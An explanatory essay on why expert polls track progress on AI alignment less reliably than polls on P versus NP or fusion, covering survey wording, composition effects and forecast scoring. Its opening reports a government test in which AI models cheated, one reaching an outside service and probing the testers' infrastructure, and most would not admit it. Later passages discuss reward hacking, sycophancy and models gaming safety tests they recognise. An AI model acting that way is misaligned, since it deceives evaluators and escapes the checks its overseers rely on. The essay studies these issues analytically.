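# How AI alignment differs from well-posed open problems when expert opinion is used to track progress

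## How a poll of experts could show progress on an unsolved problem

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. (Some researchers write of human values instead of intentions, a difference that matters for polling.) For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was testing a model's hacking ability on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat. It wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet and tried to get into the institute's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The incident caused no damage or leaks. The testers wanted to learn whether the model could do the task, and a model aligned with that wish would have stopped and reported the fault. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all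 five leading models in the institute's cyber tests cheated, and that most would not admit it afterwards.

Researchers have long polled one another about open problems. Computer scientists, for example, have voted on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which researchers who have published at leading AI venues answer questions on many topics, including the difficulty of a problem close to alignment. If the average answer changes between one round of a survey, or wave, and the next, this sometimes reflects a change in the field, but that inference rests on several steps, each of which can fail.

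### Why papers and test scores are not enough

People deciding whether to build or release a more capable AI system want to know whether alignment is keeping up. Apart Research's *Safety timelines* describes fourteen people in a room in London who drew their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas) on a whiteboard. When they turned to alignment, very few had ever estimated when someone would solve it.

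Counting papers measures effort rather than progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* illustrates this with an imagined conversation about reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not want, and sycophancy, where it flatters its users. One speaker explains that a method that fixed reward hacking but not sycophancy would be welcome, but would not clearly be progress on alignment, because researchers treat both faults as test cases for a general solution. A hundred papers on such methods might therefore add up to a lot of progress or very little.

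Benchmark scores have a different weakness. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) reduced the results of dozens of language models on twelve ability tests to a single capability score per model, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among the ability tests themselves. A better MT-Bench score may therefore mean little more than a more capable model. Those models are old now, but newer ones can recognise when they are being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models. If a model behaves well because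 it has recognised the test, its score is poor evidence of alignment.

Experts know which benchmarks are weak and which papers matter, so in principle they can allow for this when they judge progress. A poll combines their judgments into one number.

### From a research result to an average

A poll can show progress only if a research result gives experts evidence, the evidence changes their beliefs, and their answers reflect the new beliefs. Pollsters must then average the answers and compare the averages between waves of the poll.

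In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike describes how his own view of alignment changed. Leike leads alignment research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In early 2025 he was nervous enough about lying and cheating in new models to write an internal memo. Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the outcome, then showed clear improvement from the May models to the September models, and again to the November models. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. A poll that included him in early 2025 and again in January 2026 would have recorded this change.

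The audits were good evidence only if they measured the right thing. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, imagines a change in training after which testers catch fewer deceptions. The system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at working out when it would get caught, and the test results would look the same in each case. Leike partly answers this concern. His team found and removed training data that had made one model more aware of tests, and the finished model was less aware and less misaligned, so he thinks test awareness explains little of the improvement at Anthropic (he does not vouch for other companies). He also says that present work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Experts dispute whether success there is evidence about much more capable systems.

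For a poll to show progress, respondents must then see the evidence and change their views because of it. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, so many of the rest may never have seen an alignment audit. People who follow the subject closely draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Yet *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, reaches the conclusion in its title even though it describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

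The wording of a question can change experts' answers even when their beliefs are the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues split the ESPAI respondents into two halves at random. One half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that outdo humans at every task. The other half estimated the probability of such machines by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first half's answers and 34 years away in the second half's. Because the split was random, the two halves held much the same beliefs, so the question format alone doubled the estimated time.

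The choice of average can determine whether a poll shows a change. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

A summary can also misstate what the number measures. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated expert survey, LEAP, and *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead estimated the share of panelists who would pick "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to label it rapid. The institute later corrected the wording.

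A poll's average can also change between waves because different people answered. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. Suppose ten alignment researchers answer a poll on the risk of disaster, five saying 20% and five saying 60%. The mean is 40%. If two of the optimists leave the field for the same reason as Garriga-Alonso before the next wave, the mean rises to 45%. The poll becomes more pessimistic because two people were optimistic enough to leave, even though no one changed their mind. Statisticians call this a composition effect. Survey teams can check for some forms of it. For example, ESPAI went from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the old.

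### Four kinds of question

Pollsters can ask experts which way an open problem will turn out, when it will be resolved, how hard it is, or which approach will work. Asking which way P versus NP will turn out means asking whether the two classes of problem are equal, while asking the same about alignment means asking whether any method can succeed at all.

An expert can change one of these answers and keep the others. Leike came to think alignment solvable while insisting that nobody had solved it. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers safe and aligned AI possible but does not expect companies to deliver it without regulation, so he is hopeful about direction but not about the date. Dates also depend on effort. When a field gains money and researchers, the expected date of a solution moves closer even though the problem is just as hard. A date is therefore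 a poor estimate of difficulty on its own, as is a probability of success by some deadline.

Apart Research used participants' predicted dates to estimate whether alignment would be solved before AGI, but the estimate relied heavily on assumptions. The few participants who named a year for solving alignment all chose 2037 or earlier. The group took 2037 as the midpoint, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared this with a public forecast for AGI. It calculated a 58.73% chance that alignment would be solved first. One commenter objected that the calculation treats the two dates as independent, which they hardly are. The group also called the meaning of "solved" a very open question, so it gave a precise probability for an undefined event.

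Questions about approach are the hardest to use as a measure of progress. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked readers whether they agreed that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. Brazilek explained in the comments that "disagree" covered both the view that later training is sufficient and the view that the field needs a new paradigm. These are among the most optimistic and most pessimistic views in the field, respectively, so a rise in "disagree" votes could come from either optimists or pessimists.

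### Five reasons an average can change

Even when a pollster repeats a single question word for word, its average can change for five different reasons.

| Cause | What has happened | What would help to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Respondents learned something about the problem and revised their beliefs | Answers from just before and just after a known result |
| Changed meaning | Respondents read the same words differently | Asking them what they took the words to mean |
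| Changed target | The thing in question has itself altered, for instance because "AI systems" are now more capable | Tying the question to one described system |
| Changed respondents | Different people answer | A panel, meaning a fixed group that answers in every wave |
| Changed use of the scale | "Hard" or "likely" now stands for a different state of affairs (a response shift) | An anchor question about a fixed, described case |

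Only new evidence counts as progress, or the lack of it, in the sense a reader of the poll has in mind. If we simplify by assuming that the effects add, the observed change is Δ = *e* + *m* + *t* + *r* + *s*, with one term for each row of the table. The poll measures only Δ, which isn't enough to determine the five terms. A 10-point fall in perceived risk might come entirely from new evidence, or it might equally combine a 25-point fall from encouraging results with a 15-point rise because the systems have become more dangerous. An unchanged average is no easier to interpret, since two large effects can cancel.

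AI Impacts says it can accurately report changes over time because its ESPAI questions stay almost identical from year to year. This is a strength, because a jump in the results can't be blamed on a rewritten question. However, the way people understand the same words can still change. A participant in CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, a 2026 poll by a group working on compassion in AI systems, changed an answer "quite a lot" without any new evidence about alignment, after the organisers' comment showed that the question did not mean what it had seemed to. AI Impacts tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, which catches misreadings at the time of testing, but it would have to repeat these tests in every wave to catch changes in how the questions are understood.

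*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a difference between polls when several causes may be acting together. The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted ESPAI question about how probable it is that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The AI researchers in ESPAI had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience's median fell in the 40–60% band, with a mean of 50.5%. The study lists a self-selected audience, a different population, an added qualification in the question, bands in place of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. Any of these could account for part of the gap, and comparing the two groups' averages doesn't show how much each contributed.

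Each remedy in the table also tends to address only one cause. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey that was open when OpenAI announced a major new model, o3, which let the organisers compare forecasts from before and after the news. The questions can hardly have changed in meaning over seven weeks, but the early and late respondents were different people.

### What makes a problem well-posed

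A problem is well-posed, as the term is used here, if experts agree on its statement and on how to check a proposed solution, and if the statement stays the same over time. (Mathematicians who study differential equations use the term more narrowly.) P versus NP meets all three conditions. For such a problem, *m* and *t* are almost zero, so a pollster who wants to isolate the evidence needs to control only the respondents and their use of the scale.

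Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues in effect that alignment fails every test of a well-posed problem. People's intentions and values conflict, so there is no single statement of the goal. If nobody writes the intention down beforehand, almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards, so there is no reliable way to check whether the goal was met. Values also change over time, partly because AI systems influence them. The argument is strongest against alignment in general, since Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Some parts of alignment may therefore be well-posed even if the whole is not.

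The case for treating alignment polls differently from the older ones comes down to four claims, and each needs testing against what the polls have actually recorded:

1. Experts do not share one meaning of "alignment", so respondents to the same item may be answering different questions.
2. Alignment has graded outcomes, meaning results that developers can achieve to a degree, so a scale that runs from unsolved to solved has no agreed end point.
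3. The target moves as AI systems become more capable, so researchers can make progress while the remaining problem gets harder.
4. The people who know most about alignment are often the ones who campaign, raise money or build careers on a view of how hard it is, so their answers may reflect those commitments as well as the evidence.

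## What the P versus NP polls measured

Suppose someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list is easy, because a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Finding the list is much harder, because there are far too many groups of 300 to try and nobody knows a significantly faster method. The example comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with William Gasarch, the computer scientist who ran the P versus NP polls.

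P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose answers it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. If P = NP, every problem in NP can be solved quickly. A fast method for the general friends problem, with any number in place of 300, would give fast methods for all of NP, and the same is true of tens of thousands of other problems in NP.

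A fast algorithm for the friends problem would prove P = NP, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible algorithm. Of the 116 claimed solutions that Gerhard Woeginger had listed by 2016, Ken Regan (2020) counted 62 for "equal" and 49 for "not equal". He suggested that people may find it easier to imagine they have found one algorithm that works than that they have excluded infinitely many. Researchers who answer polls heavily favor "not equal".

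### Three polls and the missing "don't know"

For the first poll, Gasarch (2002) posted to theory newsgroups, emailed theorists whose addresses he had and asked the staff of the newsletter *SIGACT News*, and 100 people answered. For the second, which appeared in 2012, he asked more than 200 theorists by email and through blogs, and 152 answered. He announced the third on Computational Complexity (2018) and collected 124 responses through SurveyMonkey. He published the third poll's results in 2019 as a guest article in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

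| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| P ≠ NP, share of all respondents | 61% | 83% | 88% |
| P ≠ NP, share of those who chose a side | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Resolved before 2100, share of all respondents | 62% | 53% | 66% |
| Resolved before 2100, share of those who said before or after | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The share of all respondents who chose P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, mostly because answers other than yes and no disappeared. Among people who chose a side, the share barely changed. In 2002, 22 respondents said they didn't know, and others gave answers such as "independent", meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question. Nobody gave such answers in 2019, because the form offered only yes and no. Respondents could still leave the question blank or add a comment, but Gasarch suspects that most felt obliged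 to tick a box.

The form can't explain the whole rise, because in 2012 people still answered in their own words and "don't know" had already almost vanished. Gasarch thinks the field has matured. The mix of people who answered may also have changed, since he did not use a fixed panel.

Another question in the same polls shows how much a poll's format and respondents can affect its results. It asked about P = BPP, which roughly means that flipping coins never gives a fast algorithm any essential advantage. In 2012 only 13 people answered, and all of them agreed with the claim. In 2019, 94 people answered and 65% agreed. Gasarch also separated the respondents known to have thought seriously about P versus NP from everyone else, and 98% of these experts still accepted P = BPP, against 60% of the rest. The drop in agreement came largely from people who would probably have skipped the question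 in an email.

On P versus NP, 99% of the experts and 87% of the others chose P ≠ NP. These figures are rough, since Gasarch did not give the size of either group and a 1% minority implies at least 67 experts, too many to fit the reported totals. The direction of the gap is still plausible, so if the share of experts differs between waves, the overall result could shift even if no one changed their mind.

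### Dates moved without any progress

In the 2019 poll, 66% of respondents expected a resolution before 2100, up from 53% in 2012. This amazed Gasarch, who saw little or no progress on the problem between the polls. The number who said "never" also rose, from 5 to 11.

The rise may again be due to who answered. In 2019, 55% of the experts expected a resolution before 2100, compared with 69% of the others. The experts' figure is almost the same as in 2012, when 56% of the respondents who answered either before or after 2100 chose before, so an influx of non-experts could account for the rise.

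Another possibility is that respondents had changed their minds about the tools. Ryan Krusinga expected an earlier resolution because of advances in AI, and Tom Schaefer leaned towards a machine settling the question on its own. Of the 124 respondents, 46 chose the 2020s or 2030s, whereas only 17 of 100 in 2002 had chosen the years up to 2019. This shift towards expecting an answer sooner need not mean that respondents thought the problem was any easier.

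Even someone whose beliefs never change can give a different date in each poll. Fortnow told Gasarch that he would always say 50 years in the future. He reasons as if a proof were a random event with a constant chance of happening each year. At 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years however long people have already waited. Someone who reasons this way answers 2052 in 2002 and 2069 in 2019, and seems to have become 17 years more pessimistic. Clyde Kruskal instead kept his original answer of 2036 so that he could "be wrong only once", and his implied wait shrank by 17 years over the same period.

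Some theorists doubt that the date question has a useful answer. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can make decent probabilistic forecasts of an event that depends on new knowledge, though he was almost certain that P ≠ NP. The 2019 experts were also nearly unanimous about the answer but close to evenly split on whether a proof would come this century. This is a problem for anyone using a poll to track progress, because the predicted date is the answer that should change as the field progresses, and neither group was confident about it.

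### The question at 3 a.m.

Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP and that a proof is very far away. If P = NP, though, someone might find the decisive algorithm tomorrow. In 2019 Gasarch tested how people weigh these beliefs against each other. He asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine that three wise colleagues tell them someone has resolved the problem, but leave without saying which way. He then asked which way they thought it went.

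Bayes' rule shows what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the respondent's probability that P ≠ NP. Let *a* be the chance of a proof arriving that night if P ≠ NP, and *b* the chance of one arriving if P = NP. After the knock, the odds in favour of P ≠ NP are

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b*.

Someone who is 90% sure that P ≠ NP starts with odds of 9 to 1, and should switch to P = NP only if *b* is more than nine times *a*. Someone who is 99% sure should switch only if *b* is more than 99 times *a*. A respondent who stays with P ≠ NP may therefore be very sure of it, or may think that the two kinds of proof are about equally far off.

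Of the 89 people who answered, 72 stayed with P ≠ NP and 17 switched. Gasarch was surprised that so few switched, because he would have. He had applied the same test to his own beliefs in *My response to the Gasarch P vs NP poll* (Computational Complexity, 2011) and concluded that he was more confident that a proof would be hard than that P ≠ NP is true.

The comments showed that respondents were answering different questions, even though the mathematical statement was precise. Gasarch had named the visitors as Razborov, Wigderson and Yao, who all believe that P ≠ NP, and several respondents took this as a clue. Fortnow reasoned that complexity theorists would have proved P ≠ NP, but that a visit from three specialists in algorithms might mean P = NP. Kelly Rose inferred P = NP from the hour, because nobody would wake her for anything less. Gasarch considered naming a mixed group next time,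 until a proofreader pointed out that the question would then measure which visitors respondents respected most.

### What a fixed statement buys

These are ordinary polling faults, and they can be found because P versus NP meant the same thing in 2019 as in 2002. The 17 people who in 2002 expected a resolution by 2019 were wrong, and they cannot attribute the error to a change in what the problem meant.

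Experts can interpret new evidence differently even when the question is fixed. Between the second and third polls, László Babai found a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. The algorithm is almost fast enough to put the problem in P. Gasarch noted that this could encourage either answer. One more improvement might put the problem in P, or Babai might have reached the limit, since he and others said that current techniques could go no further. Fred Green became more hopeful. Everyone agreed that the result was a major advance, and it seemed to support the view that the problem is in P. But the share who held that view fell from about two thirds of the few who answered in 2012 to 48% in 2019, although 70% of the experts held it.

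The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows what happens when a question of this kind is answered. It concerns 3-SAT, in which a computer must find true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, faster methods may exist, but every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0, so the exponent must still grow in proportion to *n*. A method that took 2^(*n*/10) steps would be compatible with ETH. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) adds that the best possible exponent approaches *n* as the conditions get longer.

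In the 2019 poll Paul Beame remarked that a lot of research now rested on SETH, that it might well be false even if P ≠ NP, and that it would be worth asking people about both hypotheses. Gasarch promised to do so in his next poll if someone reminded him. The answer came first. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation of ETH, which also disposes of SETH because SETH implies ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, apart from a smaller factor, as

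2^(*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)).

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every constant *c*. OpenAI also supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

If Gasarch had asked the question in 2019, he could now compare each respondent's answer with the truth. Readers of a poll about a precise conjecture can make this comparison once the conjecture is settled.

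The refutation is famous, but its consequences are more limited than that fame might imply. Many results showed that a problem is hard if ETH is true. They no longer give a reason to believe those problems are hard, but as Fortnow points out, the problems may still be hard. The algorithm does not improve on what was known for some other famous problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour, and it is far too slow to bear on whether P = NP.

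Arithmetic suggests that the algorithm is also useless in practice. With base-2 logarithms and the unstated constant behind the *O* set to 1, log *n* is 16 for 65,536 variables. The square root and logarithm of 16 are both 4, so the fraction equals 1 and the bound is 2ⁿ, no better than trying every combination. Savings begin only with larger inputs, where the number of steps already has almost 20,000 digits. A larger constant would mean that savings begin at even larger inputs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, the technique behind today's practical 3-SAT programs.

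Gasarch's respondents had expected this kind of gap. In 2019, 81% said that a proof of P ≠ NP would have no big effect on practical computing, and 42% said the same of a proof that P = NP. A poll about a precise statement measures opinion about that statement, but people may care mostly about a related question.

### The proofs of 2026

ETH was refuted during a run of AI results that tested many other expectations. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that on 1 September 2026 he told Fortnow he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Both thought this might not happen for a while. A week later OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, by finding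 a counterexample.

In October the company released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted and that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer.

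At the end of the 2019 poll, respondents named other open problems they most wanted to see solved. Four chose the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs the next day. Two respondents had named the unique games conjecture, which holds that even approximate answers to certain problems are hard to find, and one had named the Erdős–Turán conjecture. OpenAI's October release included proofs of both.

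Gasarch had followed these problems for decades and was still surprised. The Erdős–Turán conjecture says that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. Mathematicians had proved this for sequences of three numbers, and Gasarch writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026) that he thought they might prove it for four, but that longer sequences were out of reach.

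Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) reviews his forecasts about unique games. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, which he calls literally right but really wrong, because he had in mind ten to twenty years rather than a few months. If a forecast names only a deadline, the scorer can't distinguish someone who foresaw the event from someone who expected it much later.

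In December 2026 Fortnow still believed that P ≠ NP and that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because researchers have no good approach to the problem. A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. If so, being confident that AI will fail would mean being confident that humans would have failed for centuries. Much of this disagreement is about how much mathematics will be done in the coming decades, rather than how hard the problem is.

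### Scoring a 60% forecast

The LEAP panel had forecast the likelihood of an event of this kind a year earlier. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median answers of 10%, 20% and 60% from 277 experts. For 2040, a quarter of them said about 30% or less and another quarter said about 81% or more.

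AI has now done this twice, with Navier–Stokes in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The usual measure of a forecast's error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the formal rules aside, the 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A perfect forecast would score 0, and a guess of 50% would score 0.25.

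This outcome is very weak evidence about whether 60% was a good estimate. Forecasts of 60% are well calibrated if about six in ten of the events they describe happen, and nobody can check that with one event. The outcome is modest evidence in favour of the forecasters who thought it more likely. An expert who said 81% gave it 2.7 times the probability that an expert who said 30% did, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by 2.7 to 1. Having 277 experts doesn't multiply this evidence, since they were all forecasting the same event.

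The shorter deadlines are a stronger test. The experts answered in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave the event only a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027. It happened about a year after the survey. That forecast scores 0.81, and the 20% forecast for 2030 scores 0.64, both much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. The median expert expected AI to succeed eventually but badly underestimated how soon, which we could not have learned from the 60% figure alone.

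However, the resolution rule may make the official result different. The question resolves to "yes" only on a credible report from the Clay Institute. If humans produced the solution with AI's help, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that Clay does not consider a problem solved until at least two years after publication. This is the main reason he gave a 2% chance for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

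On Mayland's reading, a solution from September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. The 2027 question would then resolve to "no", and the median forecast of 10% would score 0.01, which is excellent, instead of 0.81. Some panelists had the two-year rule in mind, while others seem to have forecast only when the mathematics would be done. They also disagreed about how much help counts as "substantial". The question about AI solving the Millennium problems was less precise than the problems themselves, which are stated as precisely as any in mathematics.

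The experts' written reasons are in some ways easier to judge than their numbers. Many who gave high probabilities cited a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which reporters later identified as Navier–Stokes. These experts were right about the problem and roughly right about the timing, though a rival company announced the solution. Many who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. This was a reasonable use of the historical record, but it failed because the rate of discovery changed. Others argued that language models could not supply the necessary ideas without a new architecture. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts heavily against that argument, since Claude is a language model.

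## What fusion and medicine polls measured

Fusion power and cures for disease are less well defined as problems than P versus NP, but better defined than alignment. Engineers can measure the electricity a fusion plant produces, and doctors can count the patients who survive, though no theorem settles whether the plant works or a drug cures people. Experts who forecast "fusion" or "a cure" may still have different tests in mind, and the choice of test can move a forecast by decades.

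### Five things people call fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. The fuel has to be heated into a plasma (an electrically charged gas) hotter than the core of the sun, so a machine consumes a lot of energy before the fuel releases any. People have announced or promised success at five different points.

| Endpoint | Test | First achieved |
|---|---|---|
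| Ignition | The reaction heats its own fuel enough to sustain itself | 2021, at the US National Ignition Facility (NIF) |
| Net energy from the plasma | Fusion releases more energy than the machine delivered to the fuel | December 2022, at NIF |
| Net electricity | A plant generates more electricity than it consumes | Not yet |
| Power to the grid | A fusion plant supplies customers | Not yet |
| Competitive power | The electricity is cheap enough to sell against other sources | Not yet |

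The date for ignition is 2021, when NIF first exceeded the Lawson criterion, a physical threshold for a self-sustaining reaction, according to heise's *Nuclear fusion*. As of August 2026, NIF was still the only machine to have produced net energy from the plasma. That month, Shankland (2026) explained in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* why the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expected to be next.

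Net energy from the plasma is easy to mistake for net electricity. NIF fires lasers at a pellet of fuel, and in December 2022 the pellet released more energy than the lasers delivered to it. But running the lasers took about 100 times the energy released, according to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021) counts this cost by defining a "wall-plug" gain:

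*Q*wp = fusion power released / power drawn from the grid.

NIF's 2022 experiment had a *Q*wp of about 0.01. The paper treats *Q*wp = 1 as fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight. A plant at that level would still not produce net electricity, because it loses energy when it turns heat into electricity. If it converts 40% of the heat, it needs a *Q*wp of 2.5 just to power itself. The paper's rule of thumb is that practical fusion requires a *Q*wp of about 10, a thousand times NIF's result.

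Rewording a fusion goal can make it easier to meet. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the American company Helion changed the stated goal for its Polaris prototype from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which any amount of electricity would satisfy. Helion said the old term was not well defined, but Neuhauser notes that it is commonly used to mean generating more electricity than the reactor consumes.

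Helion's first commercial plant has a similar history. In September 2024 Jackie Siebens, Helion's head of public affairs, told a Senate hearing that the company was on track to have a commercially operating plant in 2028 (McKenzie, 2024). In 2026 she said that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" in 2028 on its website but doesn't define them. A 2024 forecast that the plant would be operating in 2028 could turn out right or wrong depending on what counts as operating.

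### Forty years of "years away"

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) checked the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 texts published between 1986 and 2022 by searching academic databases for work on fusion with phrases such as "years away" and following references from one text to another. For each text, they recorded the number of years and whether it referred to a demonstration plant (the first to supply the grid) or the first commercial plant.

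Takeda and his co-authors acknowledge that their review was not systematic, and their search terms favoured texts that repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. Eleven of the 26 estimates for a commercial plant are versions of this joke. They took these at face value, assuming that an author who quotes a figure agrees with it. One book mentions the notion that fusion is always 50 years away in order to dispel it, and they counted the book as an estimate of 50 years. They also mixed up endpoints in places. One text dated the first burning plasma, a milestone in physics, to 2035 at the earliest, and they counted this as a forecast of a demonstration plant.

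The review fits two models to these numbers. The "constant progress" model is a straight line,

*X* = *a* + *bt*,

where *X* is the number of years away and *t* is the year of publication. If experts kept predicting the same date, *X* would fall by one every year and *b* would be −1. If the joke were exactly right, *b* would be 0. The fitted slope was −0.25 for a demonstration plant and −0.43 for a commercial one, so for every ten years that passed, the expected dates receded by about 7.5 and 5.7 years respectively. Neither slope is significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.21 and 0.17), which means the straight lines can't rule out the joke.

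The "dynamic progress" model, which allows the line to bend, fits much better than the straight lines. It explains 34% of the variation for demonstration plants and 45% for commercial ones, compared with 7% and 8%. On these curves, the expected wait for a commercial plant peaked at 53 years in 2001, and the wait for a demonstration plant peaked at 29.2 years in 2006. The review concludes that scientists now believe fusion is only 17.8 years away. That figure comes from the curve for demonstration plants, so it refers to the first power on the grid, not a commercial industry.

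Adding each distance to the year it applies to gives the date that experts had in mind:

| Year of estimate | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The predicted date for fusion slipped by almost 30 years over two decades and then held steady. This is better news for fusion than the joke that it is always decades away suggests, but the trend comes from a parabola fitted to scattered points. Extending the parabola would put the arrival of fusion in about 2031, which few experts would accept as a forecast.

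The change may also be partly due to a shift in sources. Different people wrote the texts in each decade, and several of the latest entries report the plans of private companies, most of which did not exist in 2000. Takeda co-founded one, Kyoto Fusioneering. In May 2026 he told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away. That estimate was four years old by then, so repeating it unchanged moves the predicted date from 2040 to 2044.

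### Companies, academies and outside forecasters

Fusion companies have the most to gain from predicting early dates. Their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association (FIA), has surveyed them every year since 2021, and 53 took part in the survey for *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025). Of the 41 that said when they would deliver power to the grid themselves, 31 (76%) chose 2035 or earlier. Asked when the first fusion plant anywhere would do so, only 24 of 45 (53%) chose 2035 or earlier.

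A company that expects to supply the grid by 2035 should also expect the first plant by then. Eight companies skipped the question about the first plant, and the two results are consistent only if at least seven of those eight were among the 31 that expected to supply the grid by 2035. It seems more likely that some companies gave their official plan when asked about themselves and a forecast when asked about the industry.

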